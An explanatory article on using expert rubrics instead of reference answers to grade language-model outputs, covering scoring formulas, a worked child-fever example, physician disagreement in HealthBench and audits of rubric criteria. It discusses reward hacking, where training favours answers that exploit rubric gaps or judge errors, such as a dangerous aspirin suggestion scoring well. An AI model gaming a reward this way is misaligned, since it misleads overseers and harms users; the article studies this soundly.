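# Expert-written rubrics as partial substitutes for full reference answers

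## What a reference answer and a rubric each tell a judge

In the training and testing of language models, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for what a good answer to one task must contain and avoid. A reference answer is a complete answer that somebody has accepted as correct or good. Both help a judge (some papers say verifier or grader) decide how good a new answer is. The judge may be a person but is often another language model. Well-known collections of expert rubrics include HealthBench, for medical conversations, and PaperBench, for attempts to replicate research papers. How far a rubric can replace a reference answer depends first on what information each contains.

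Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare a multiple-choice answer with the key or run a model's code against tests. Most questions in medicine, law and research have no key, because two competent professionals will answer in different words and sometimes with different advice. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) review older ways of scoring such answers. Human graders cost too much to use at scale. Word-overlap measures penalize synonyms and abbreviations. Similarity scores from small language models handle differences in wording better, but these models lack a large model's world knowledge.

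Word matching fails even on short factual questions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people label 141 answers to such questions. Exact matching against the accepted answers had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. These mistaken rejections came from paraphrases, incomplete lists of accepted answers and partly wrong references.

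### What the judge has in front of it

A judge can work from the question alone, the question and a reference answer, or the question and a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a prompt for each case, and all three ask for a rating from 1 to 10. A judge given only the question must rely on its own knowledge, and if that doesn't include the right dose of a drug, the judge cannot spot a wrong one. A rubric-free judgment is an overall verdict that a judge reaches without seeing the rubric.

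A reference answer supplies the missing knowledge, but prompts differ in how the judge should use it. In the basic set-up described in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference and the new answer, and returns correct or incorrect. The strict prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference, and it bars the judge from using outside knowledge. The prompt from Gunjal and colleagues is looser and treats the reference as a benchmark of quality. Warner and colleagues noticed that some recent judges have enough outside knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, which they describe as both a benefit and a problem.

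The instructions for using a reference matter as much as the reference itself. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with human ones. With the paper's own prompt and no reference, the models agreed with people 73.7% of the time. Agreement was 74.0% and 74.8% with two earlier prompts that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on using it. It was 79.1% with a prompt that instructed the models to check facts against the reference and to discourage content beyond it.

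A reference answer doesn't show which of its sentences matter or which other answers would have been just as good. Feng and colleagues measured the second omission. Among 624 answers, a judge with only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. Those references were lists of short answers. A single long answer probably leaves out more, because it shows only one of many ways to handle a problem.

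A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, and the judge usually marks each one met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues print both a reference answer and a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but recommends about 150 mEq at first because correcting everything at once is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. Using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq earn 5 points each, while interpreting one of the blood values earns 2. These points rank the parts of the answer by importance, which the reference does not do. But a language model wrote this rubric from the reference and included the reference's recommended dose as a criterion, so a rubric like this repackages a reference answer and still requires one.

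In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote rubrics that give each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to +10. A weight of +8 to +10 marks something the answer fails without, and +1 to +3 marks an optional extra. Negative weights are for faults, with −8 to −10 reserved for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. The writers had to put one thing in each criterion, phrase it so that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it, and include all the information needed to check it. This last rule lets a judge without expertise apply an expert's rubric. For example, a judge who does not know the right drug can check "names paracetamol" but not "names the right drug". Together, the criteria also had to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which is much harder to verify.

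Each of these rubrics is written for one task, whereas a generic rubric applies the same criteria to every question. Gunjal and colleagues tried a generic rubric that checks whether the answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place both kinds on one scale, from principles fixed before anyone sees the question to criteria that depend on it. A generic rubric needs no new work for each question, but it gives the judge little information beyond the question itself, because a criterion such as "contains correct information" does not specify which information is correct.

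### From criteria to a score

For each criterion *j* with weight *w*, let *g* be 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if not. The score of an answer is then

$$S=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same scoring rule that HealthBench uses. The score is the total weight of all criteria the answer meets, including negative ones, divided by the total weight of all positive criteria. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and an answer with serious faults can score below zero.

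Calling a negative criterion "met" is awkward, because it means that the fault is present. The grading prompt in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, includes several examples to explain this. For instance, a concise answer does not meet "Is overly verbose", so the judge should return false.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example of a negative criterion. A user describes a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping. The rubric gives +10 for telling the user in the first sentences to call for help, +7 for mentioning fluids, +8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer earns only the 7 points for fluids and incurs the penalty, so it scores (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. Their procedure raises that score to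 zero. Akyürek and colleagues apply this floor of zero only to a model's average over all questions, so a harmful answer's negative score still lowers the average.

Other versions give credit for faults avoided. Mahmoud and colleagues add the size of each negative weight to the score when the answer does not have the fault, and divide by the total size of all weights. Akyürek and colleagues propose a rescaling between the lowest and highest possible scores, for comparing categories of criteria. The two look different but are algebraically the same. If *N* is the total size of the negative weights and *P* the total of the positive ones, both come to

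$$S'=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,g_j+N}{P+N}$$

Under this version a blank answer, which commits no false claims, can score well above zero.

A further option is to word the fault as something avoided ("avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight. Sign and wording then have to agree, and they do not always. Gunjal and colleagues print two such criteria, both with weight −1. One describes a fault, that the answer does not mention the risks of overcorrection. The other says the answer must *not* make a certain mistaken assumption. Read literally, it would take a point from an answer that got this right. (Their training runs used category labels instead of the printed numbers.)

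The formula assumes that the judge scores each criterion and a program adds up the scores, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This avoids tuning the weights, but nobody can tell exactly how each criterion affected the rating.

Exact-match checking is the simplest case of the formula. The rubric has one criterion, "the final answer equals the known correct answer", with weight 1, so the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as Gunjal and colleagues point out. A strict comparison with a reference answer also fits the formula, with the single criterion "means the same as the reference".

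### One question, three answers

Suppose a parent asks what to do tonight for her four-year-old, who has had a temperature of 38.7 °C since the afternoon but is drinking and has no rash. A doctor writes this reference answer: give the child paracetamol at the packet dose for her age, keep offering drinks, do not undress her or sponge her down, check on her during the night, and call the 111 helpline or a GP if a rash or another sign of illness appears. The case is invented, but the advice on cooling and when to call follows a leaflet from Kingston and Richmond NHS.

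Three models reply. Answer A paraphrases the reference's advice. Answer B checks that the child does not have asthma and then recommends ibuprofen at the packet dose. It also recommends checking on her overnight and ringing the GP if a rash or any other new symptom appears. It leaves out drinks because the parent has said the child is drinking. Answer C recommends paracetamol at the packet dose, drinks, and a call to 111 if a rash or another sign of illness appears. But it also says that half an adult aspirin is safe if the fever has not fallen in an hour. This is false, and the leaflet warns against aspirin for anyone under 16 because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness.

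The table scores the three answers on a rubric that the same doctor might have written, and then with a strict reference judge.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen at the packet dose for her age | +7 | met | met | met |
| Says to call 111 or a GP if a rash or other sign of illness appears | +8 | met | met | met |
| Says to keep offering drinks | +3 | met | not met | met |
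| Says to check on her during the night | +2 | met | met | not met |
| Advises undressing her or sponging her down | −6 | not met | not met | not met |
| **Rubric score** | | 20/20 = 1.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| **Strict reference verdict** | | correct | incorrect | incorrect |

The strict judge rejects B because ibuprofen is not paracetamol, and it may not use the knowledge that either would work. It should also reject C, for adding a drug that the reference does not mention, so sound advice and dangerous advice get the same mark. The rubric treats B more fairly because its author allowed both drugs, but it scores C above B. A looser judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 against the reference might well rank them correctly, but it would already need to know about aspirin, as would a judge given only the question.

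Adding "Recommends aspirin" with a weight of −10 would lower C's score to 8/20, or 0.40. But the doctor would have had to anticipate aspirin, leftover antibiotics, and any other harmful advice a model might give. A broader criterion, "contains no false medical claims", would cover all of these, but to apply it the judge would need the medical knowledge that an expert's rubric is meant to supply.

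Mahmoud and colleagues call criteria that give credit for containing something presence-based, and criteria that check for falsehoods or unwanted content absence-based. The sign of a criterion's weight doesn't determine its type. For example, the −10 criterion in the haemophilia case penalises a response for failing to send the user for emergency help, so it checks for the presence of a warning.

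### When the score is wrong

The fault in C's score of 0.90 comes from a rubric gap, an aspect of quality that no criterion covers. The judge marked every criterion correctly. A judge error is a criterion marked met when it is not, or the reverse. For example, if a fourth answer said "give her some paracetamol" without mentioning the dose, a careless judge might still award the 7 points. This mistake is easier to make because the doctor put the drug and the dose into one criterion. In their prompt, Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the judge to return false unless every part of a criterion is met, with an exception for lists of examples after words like "such as".

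It helps to measure judge errors and rubric gaps separately, because the first call for a better judge and the second for a better rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues look for judge errors by giving the same answers and rubric to a panel of three stronger models. To find rubric gaps, they have strong models compare answers with and without the rubric, and look at where the preferences differ. Both checks are imperfect. The panel may share some of the judge's blind spots, as they acknowledge, and a judgment made without the rubric can also be wrong.

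Both problems get worse when the score becomes a reward for training, called the rubric reward. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times (16 times in the runs by Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores every answer. The training algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The rubric affects the model only through this one number per answer. Shan and Shao include in the usual objective a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which slows the process but does not change what earns reward. If A, B and C formed one group, their average would be about 0.92. B falls short of it by 0.067 and C by 0.017, so training would discourage B's sound ibuprofen advice four times as strongly as C's aspirin advice. If the group contained only B and C, training would encourage the aspirin advice. Rubric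 exploitation is a gain in rubric reward that comes from judge errors or rubric gaps, without a matching gain in quality. On a test, a gap does harm only if some answer happens to fall into it, but training makes such answers more common each time one of them beats the average.

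## Arguments for and against specifying an answer instead of writing it

People accept the risk of rubric gaps because they expect two benefits. A rubric should cost less than a reference answer, and it should work on tasks for which nobody can write one. That expectation rests on five premises:

1. An expert can list what a good answer requires without composing the answer, and the list takes less work.
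2. One rubric gives high marks to many different good answers, while a reference shows only one.
3. A rubric gives partial credit for partial work.
4. An answer that meets the criteria is a good answer.
5. A judge who could not produce the answer can still tell whether it meets the criteria.

### Listing requirements without knowing the answer

Some criteria state the answer, so whoever writes them must already know it. The guide for rubric writers in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, rejects "Calculates the length of side AB" and recommends "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". Somebody has to do the geometry before writing the second version. The guide also asks writers to cover the ideal answer so fully that a reader could reconstruct it from the rubric, which makes the finished rubric a reference answer divided into criteria. *Rubricon*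 (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, likewise describes a rubric as "the recipe for the ideal answer".

Other criteria state only a property that anyone can check. Annotators for *RubricBench* (2026), a collection of human-written rubrics, worked from the instruction alone, before seeing any response. For example, an annotator can write that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes without planning a route. The prompt that generates rubrics for *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a rule opposite to GIM's. It lets a model note that the better of two responses correctly called Zeus a myth, but requires the model to replace this observation with a general principle that omits the fact.

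Leaving facts out of a rubric can shift the expert's work to the judge. A criterion like "names the right drug", for example, leaves the judge to work out which drug is right. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, a system that revises its rubrics during training and favours those that help a fixed judge separate better responses from worse ones. Its criteria moved from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specifics, such as that the answer is 144, derived from a perimeter of 48. This suggests that criteria that included the answer helped the judge more.

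A rubric mostly saves the work of composing an answer, and only sometimes the work of finding one. For the feverish child in the earlier example, the doctor's reference was a single sentence, and a rubric with weights probably took longer to write. For a large program, composing is most of the work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days per paper. One criterion is that part of a model sorts its reward values into 32 bins, a detail an expert can take from the paper without writing any code. The original researchers' code would also have made a poor reference, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs.

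Even so, each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours to write, with help from one of the replicated paper's original authors, who had already done the research. Programmers face the same difficulty when they try to prove software correct, because a precise statement of what a program should do can take as long to write as the program. PaperBench shows that experts can specify a solved problem without solving it again, but it doesn't show that they can specify an unsolved one.

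### Many good answers, and partial credit

A rubric accepts different answers on a point only if its author allowed for them. If the fever rubric had named only paracetamol, it would have been as rigid as the reference answer. A rubric is less strict than a reference answer about anything it does not mention, such as the order of the advice, but this lets bad answers pass as well as good ones.

The annotators of *RubricBench* wrote down essential conditions rather than an exhaustive checklist. Most good answers will meet such conditions, but mediocre answers can too. Excluding the mediocre ones requires more criteria, and each addition may penalise a good answer that took another approach. Answer B in the fever example lost points this way for leaving out drinks. A rubric also fixes one view of what matters, much as a reference fixes one way to answer. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that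 many other rubrics for their papers would be equally valid.

Partial credit is easier to defend with a rubric than with a reference answer. PaperBench has separate criteria for whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues point out that matching results would be enough to define a replication. But with those criteria alone, an agent that wrote sound code and hit one crash could score nothing, and the benchmark would not register gradual improvement. A judge with a reference answer can also give 6 out of 10, but nobody can tell from that score which parts earned credit.

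Adding up rubric points assumes that each part of an answer has some value without the others. That is reasonable for a replication, where working code helps the next person even if the final experiment failed. It is less reasonable for a prescription that gets the drug, schedule and warnings right but gives ten times the correct dose. A large negative weight for that error would fix this case, provided the rubric's author expected it.

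### Why requirements are easier to list than errors

An answer can go wrong in far more ways than there are things it must contain. If a question asks for a dose, the right answer is one number or a narrow range, and every other number is an error. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting an answer should have, but can hardly list every way it could be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. They suggest this matters because presence-based criteria carry most of the weight in the rubrics they examined.

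Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the same imbalance with two terms from information retrieval. A rubric reward usually measures recall, the weighted share of the wanted content that appears in the answer. It leaves out precision, which they define as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{statements that are both necessary and correct}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

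The aspirin advice lowers answer C's precision but doesn't change its recall. However, measuring precision requires a judge who can tell whether each statement is true.

Guides for rubric writers try to cover some of the errors. *Rubricon* tells writers to anticipate flaws and add criteria that begin "Does not ...". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns against rubrics in which every criterion says the response mentions something. The prompt for *RubricHub* (2026), a large set of model-written rubrics, asks for 3 to 25 penalty criteria based on the question and a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues see negative criteria as a way to catch frequent or high-risk errors. That aim is realistic, but it leaves rare and unfamiliar errors uncovered.

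An author can sometimes cover a whole class of errors by forbidding everything outside a list. "Recommends no medicine other than paracetamol or ibuprofen" would catch aspirin, leftover antibiotics and drugs the doctor never thought of, and a judge needs little medical knowledge to apply it. But it would also penalise a sensible reminder to give the child her regular asthma inhaler. Such a list works when the author knows all the acceptable options, but it removes some of the tolerance that made the rubric attractive.

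### Incomplete contracts and paying for measured work

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why people normally cannot write one. The parties cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot enforce a term when they cannot verify a breach. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in the reward functions of AI systems are likewise routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every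 input-output pair.

All of these reasons apply to the fever rubric. The doctor did not foresee aspirin, had no time to write a hundred penalties, and could not rely on the judge, which plays the role of the court, to enforce a general ban on false claims.

Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A hired worker with an equally narrow contract would walk around the vase, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things. A judge that gives an overall verdict can likewise penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, if it knows enough to recognise the fault, but a judge that only marks the listed criteria cannot.

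Reference answers are incomplete too. A judge that grades strictly against a reference answer rejects content the author did not foresee, as with the ibuprofen advice, while under a rubric such content does not affect the score, as with the aspirin advice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that rewarding only the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no incentive at all. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor neglects these entirely. For a fixed fee, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for some of both. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on punctuality earns extra money. Both kinds of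 work are equally tiring, so the contractor puts every hour into punctuality. This makes the job worthless to the owner, so the best bonus is zero.

Their more general model allows the two activities to help or hinder each other. Suppose the employer can measure activity 1 exactly and activity 2 not at all, and the worker does some of both. The best rate of pay for activity 1 is then

$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

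Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more of activities 1 and 2. *C*₁₂ is how much extra work on one activity raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the worker's cost of doing more of activity 2 rises as they do more of it. If the activities compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less than *B*₁ for activity 1. If they support each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than *B*₁.

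A rubric reward measures whether an answer includes the listed content, but often doesn't measure accuracy or brevity. Whether rewarding the listed content comes at the expense of the other two is an empirical question. A model that adds claims to meet more criteria has more chances to be wrong and writes longer answers. But a model that learns pharmacology to meet dosing criteria might become more accurate elsewhere.

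The economic model does not fully apply to language models, which do not get tired or work for wages. The fixed fee also has no useful equivalent, because a model learns nothing from training if every answer earns the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a milder lesson, that designers should sometimes weaken or omit an easily measured reward when they cannot reward something else that matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully, which suggests combining a rubric with some check on what it omits. These arguments apply mainly to training. Agents tested on PaperBench do not see its rubrics, so they cannot shift their effort toward the listed items during the test.

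### Is checking easier than producing?

Everyday experience supports the premise that a judge can check what it could not produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check. Similarly, a team needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes little time.

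John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution seems easier than producing one because the intuition comes from a biased sample, the problems in NP. These are roughly the computational problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. This is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

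One commenter replied that a checker can refuse difficult cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the pile is so close to six inches that it takes a precision instrument to measure. A customer can likewise send back any program that does not obviously halt. A defender of the post answered that this is less promising against an adversary, who will look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every mistake.

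The discussion then turned to software security. The first commenter conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a vulnerability, but said it is usually easy to confirm one once somebody has pointed it out, so AI systems could help by finding candidates. Another participant objected that fixing each reported problem never shows that none remain. A third suggested that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one and that, separately, finding a telling example is harder than confirming it.

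That distinction applies to rubrics. A judge can confirm "recommends about 150 mEq" by finding one sentence, but to confirm "contains no false claims" it must check every sentence, and each may need an expert. Wentworth's objection is therefore a serious problem for broad criteria about what an answer must not contain, but only a minor one for criteria that state a fact the answer must include. Training also creates the adversarial pressure, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because it reinforces whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

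Rubric authors can still borrow the commenter's idea of refusing difficult cases by requiring an answer to show its calculation or cite a source for each dose, which is easier for the judge to check. Similarly, another commenter pointed out that no method can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is easy.

### Tasks that no expert can do

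In another post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and says this would imply that delegation is fundamentally viable. Whether checking is easy matters most for work that no single expert can do. Some of these tasks are too large for one person. For example, a merger may need tax, employment and competition lawyers, each of whom can write the criteria for one part. For other tasks, nobody knows the answer.

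Suppose doctors ask a model what causes a childhood fever syndrome that medicine cannot yet explain. They could still write these criteria:

- The explanation accounts for the age at which the recorded cases began.
- It does not blame a virus that earlier studies have ruled out.
- It proposes an experiment whose result could count against it.
- It separates established findings from guesses.

Experts who don't know the answer cannot write a criterion such as "names a mutation in gene X as the cause", because that is what they want to find out. They also cannot give the right weight to an intermediate step whose importance nobody has recognised, or penalise a tempting mistake that nobody has yet understood. The criteria they can write are all necessary conditions, so the rubric can eliminate poor candidates, but a wrong explanation could still meet every criterion.

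Sometimes a single criterion is enough to judge an answer. Mathematicians can write "the proof passes a proof checker" for a theorem that none of them can prove. Doctors can write "the drug lowers fever in a controlled trial" before anyone has found the drug, but then the judge has to run a trial. In both cases the criterion is authoritative because it relies on an outside test, not because an expert wrote it. PaperBench gives no evidence about unsolved tasks like these, because it covers only research that somebody had already completed.

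### Judge reliability and rubric detail

In an appendix to PaperBench, Starace and colleagues point out that the more reliable a judge is, the less finely a rubric needs to divide the task. They call this a trade-off between "careful specification and delegation to the judge" and leave studying it to future work. For their own rubrics they chose detailed specification, dividing each requirement until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each part in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria for 20 papers.

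Dividing a requirement into narrower ones moves decisions from the judge to the rubric's author. The top-level requirement in one PaperBench rubric is that the paper has been reproduced. To apply that alone, a judge would have to decide which experiments matter, what counts as a correct implementation and how close the results must be. In the criterion about the 32 bins, the author has already made those decisions, and the judge only has to find the relevant code. Division also limits the effect of a judge's mistake. An error on one of 100 equally weighted criteria changes the score by one percentage point, while an error on a single overall criterion reverses the result.

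A little evidence suggests that the trade-off is real. Shan and Shao cite work on self-revising rubrics which suggests that smaller judges may need more precise criteria, while larger judges can tolerate coarser ones. PaperBench divides its rubrics finely, but its judge still needs the paper and, where necessary, notes containing reference information that the agents do not see.

If judges become more reliable, rubric authors can stop dividing a task into smaller criteria sooner, which would make rubrics less work to write. But grading with the single criterion "the paper has been reproduced" is close to grading without a rubric, and its accuracy depends almost entirely on the judge's own knowledge. Dividing the task more finely reduces judge errors but doesn't fill gaps in the rubric. If the author forgets a requirement while dividing the task, even an excellent judge must ignore a fault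 that it might have noticed under the broader criterion.

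## Physician-written rubrics for medical answers

OpenAI released the medical benchmark HealthBench in 2025, and researchers elsewhere have since tested how well its rubrics work. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties produced about 5,000 health conversations and wrote a rubric for each. The median rubric has 11 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10, and the language model GPT-4.1 judges each criterion separately.

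The haemophilia rubric quoted earlier is one of these. In it, a physician ranks what matters most in a dangerous situation, using four short criteria: calling for help, fluids, clotting factor and emergency care. But an answer could meet all four and still give a wrong infusion rate, add a drug that makes bleeding worse or cite an invented study.

About 86% of HealthBench's criteria are each specific to one conversation. The rest are copies of 34 shared criteria. Physicians wrote these in advance and attached one to a conversation if at least two-thirds of the clinicians consulted thought it was relevant.

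OpenAI counts 48,562 criteria, while Farrow and colleagues count 57,237, of which 8,053 are shared and 49,184 are question-specific. Most of the difference probably comes from counting a shared criterion every time it appears. Counting each of the 34 shared criteria only once would remove 8,019 entries and leave 49,218, still 656 more than OpenAI's count. Some question-specific criteria may repeat each other word for word, but this is a guess.

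### Do physicians agree on whether an answer meets a criterion?

A rubric is a firm standard only if the people who apply it mostly agree. To check its model judge, OpenAI asked physicians whether answers met certain shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. These cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one criterion with one answer. The physicians said yes 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two people who said yes at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

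To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model:

$$y=\mu+a_{\text{physician}}+b_{\text{criterion}}+e$$

Here *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, *μ* is the average, *a* is the physician's leniency, *b* is how easy the criterion is to meet, and *e* is everything else. Physicians' leniency accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, the choice of criterion for 15.8%, and *e* for the other 81.8%.

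Borgohain and Mariathas interpret that 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgment, which overstates the noise. The model has no term for the answer, so the difference between an answer that plainly meets a criterion and one that plainly doesn't ends up in *e*, even when every physician agrees about both. The paper also reports that pairs of physicians who judged the same case differed 22% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of about 0.11 (half of 0.22), against a total of 0.18. On that basis, roughly 59 of the 81.8 percentage points come from disagreement or inconsistent judging, and roughly 23 from real differences between answers.

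That is still a lot of disagreement, and it is hard to predict. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A model given the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion did no better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on.

Missing information was one of the few factors linked to disagreement between physicians. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for conversations that physicians had separately labelled as lacking context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% for those with no uncertainty. It was 13.4% when the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. So physicians can agree on how to judge an answer even when the medicine is uncertain, provided the question is well specified. But better questions would not remove most of the disagreement,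 because these labels explain only about 3% of it.

The data are seriously limited because 94.1% of cases had exactly two raters. Nearly every disagreement is therefore between two physicians, with no majority to suggest which of them is unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so there is no way to measure how often physicians would disagree with their own earlier marks.

The judgments also cover only the 34 shared criteria, which are vaguer than most of HealthBench. Farrow and colleagues found that two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same mark on 70.7% of shared criteria and 87.6% of question-specific ones. Physicians might also agree more on criteria like "names paracetamol" than on ones like "contains no errors", but these data can't show whether they do.

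If a physician's rubric is the standard, whether a borderline answer passes can depend on which physician applies it. This matters more when judging a single answer than in a benchmark, where random differences largely average out over thousands of questions. A reference answer would not necessarily make grading more consistent, because physicians could also disagree about whether a new answer is as good as the reference. OpenAI's data include no such comparison.

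The same labels support OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that this agreement is little evidence of accuracy. They examined the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The clinicians disagreed with each other on 1,258 cases, about a quarter, and all three gave the same mark on 3,380.

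If those 3,380 marks are right and GPT-4.1 is wrong about everything else, GPT-4.1 is 66% accurate and the clinicians are about 88% accurate. If GPT-4.1 is right every time, the clinicians are only 78.5% accurate. Both extremes are implausible, but they fit the labels equally well. Agreement cannot show who is right without some source of truth outside the clinicians' opinions. This is a weakness for a criterion about factual errors, where the rubric gives the judge the least help.

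### Checking criteria against guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid used clinical practice guidelines as an outside check on the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a smaller benchmark that OpenAI released in 2026. Its 525 tasks are drawn from real conversations in which clinicians used AI systems to discuss a patient's care, write documents or look for evidence. Its 190 physicians wrote 1,135 criteria, or about two per task, compared with more than eleven per conversation in HealthBench.

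Kaul and Khurshid had a language model set aside non-clinical criteria, such as those on formatting, and checked its choices by hand. The model then searched guidelines and similar documents for a passage supporting each remaining criterion.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline does not cover it | 67 |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
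| The criterion is not clinical | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) are supported. Kaul and Khurshid claim only 86%, to allow for an error rate of up to 3% in the sorting. At either percentage, few of the criteria look like one physician's eccentric opinion. The 28 contradicted criteria are worth rechecking, but they are not necessarily wrong, since a physician may know of newer evidence or have a good reason to treat an unusual patient differently.

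A criterion supported by a guideline may still be wrong for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines set general professional standards, take years to write and simplify treatment into decision trees that people can follow. They describe a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart disease and swollen feet. Her doctor recognised that her diltiazem was causing the swelling, and that the diuretic given to treat it was lowering her potassium. The doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the diuretic. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, followed the heart-failure guidelines and recommended increasing the diuretic. A criterion that rewarded this advice could have been based on a guideline, but it would have penalised the doctor's successful treatment.

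Kaul and Khurshid use the audit to support their suspicion that clinicians who write benchmark criteria defer to official documents instead of drawing on their full experience. They compare the 86% with studies of medical practice in which only 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. The comparison is weak, because finding a passage that supports a criterion is much easier than giving a patient all the recommended care. But if they are right, many of these criteria contain information that a judge could have found in a guideline, and the physician's main contribution was choosing which parts applied.

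The audit also examined only the criteria already in the rubrics. A rubric with two well-supported criteria can lack one for the most dangerous mistake an answer could make, and every entry in the table would look the same. Finding such omissions requires testing rubrics on answers that contain known errors.

### Planting errors in answers

To produce such answers, Farrow and colleagues first had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. LiveMedBench is a collection of real medical cases from the internet, with rubrics that a model writes from reference answers. Two other models then identified which of 13 types of error would fit each answer. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted one error without access to the rubric and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

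A program checked that the edit was small enough for its type. Another model checked that the error was present, that it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. If an altered answer failed a check, the model that inserted the error got one more attempt. Each benchmark's usual judge then scored the original and the altered answer separately on the same rubric. The judge was GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional.

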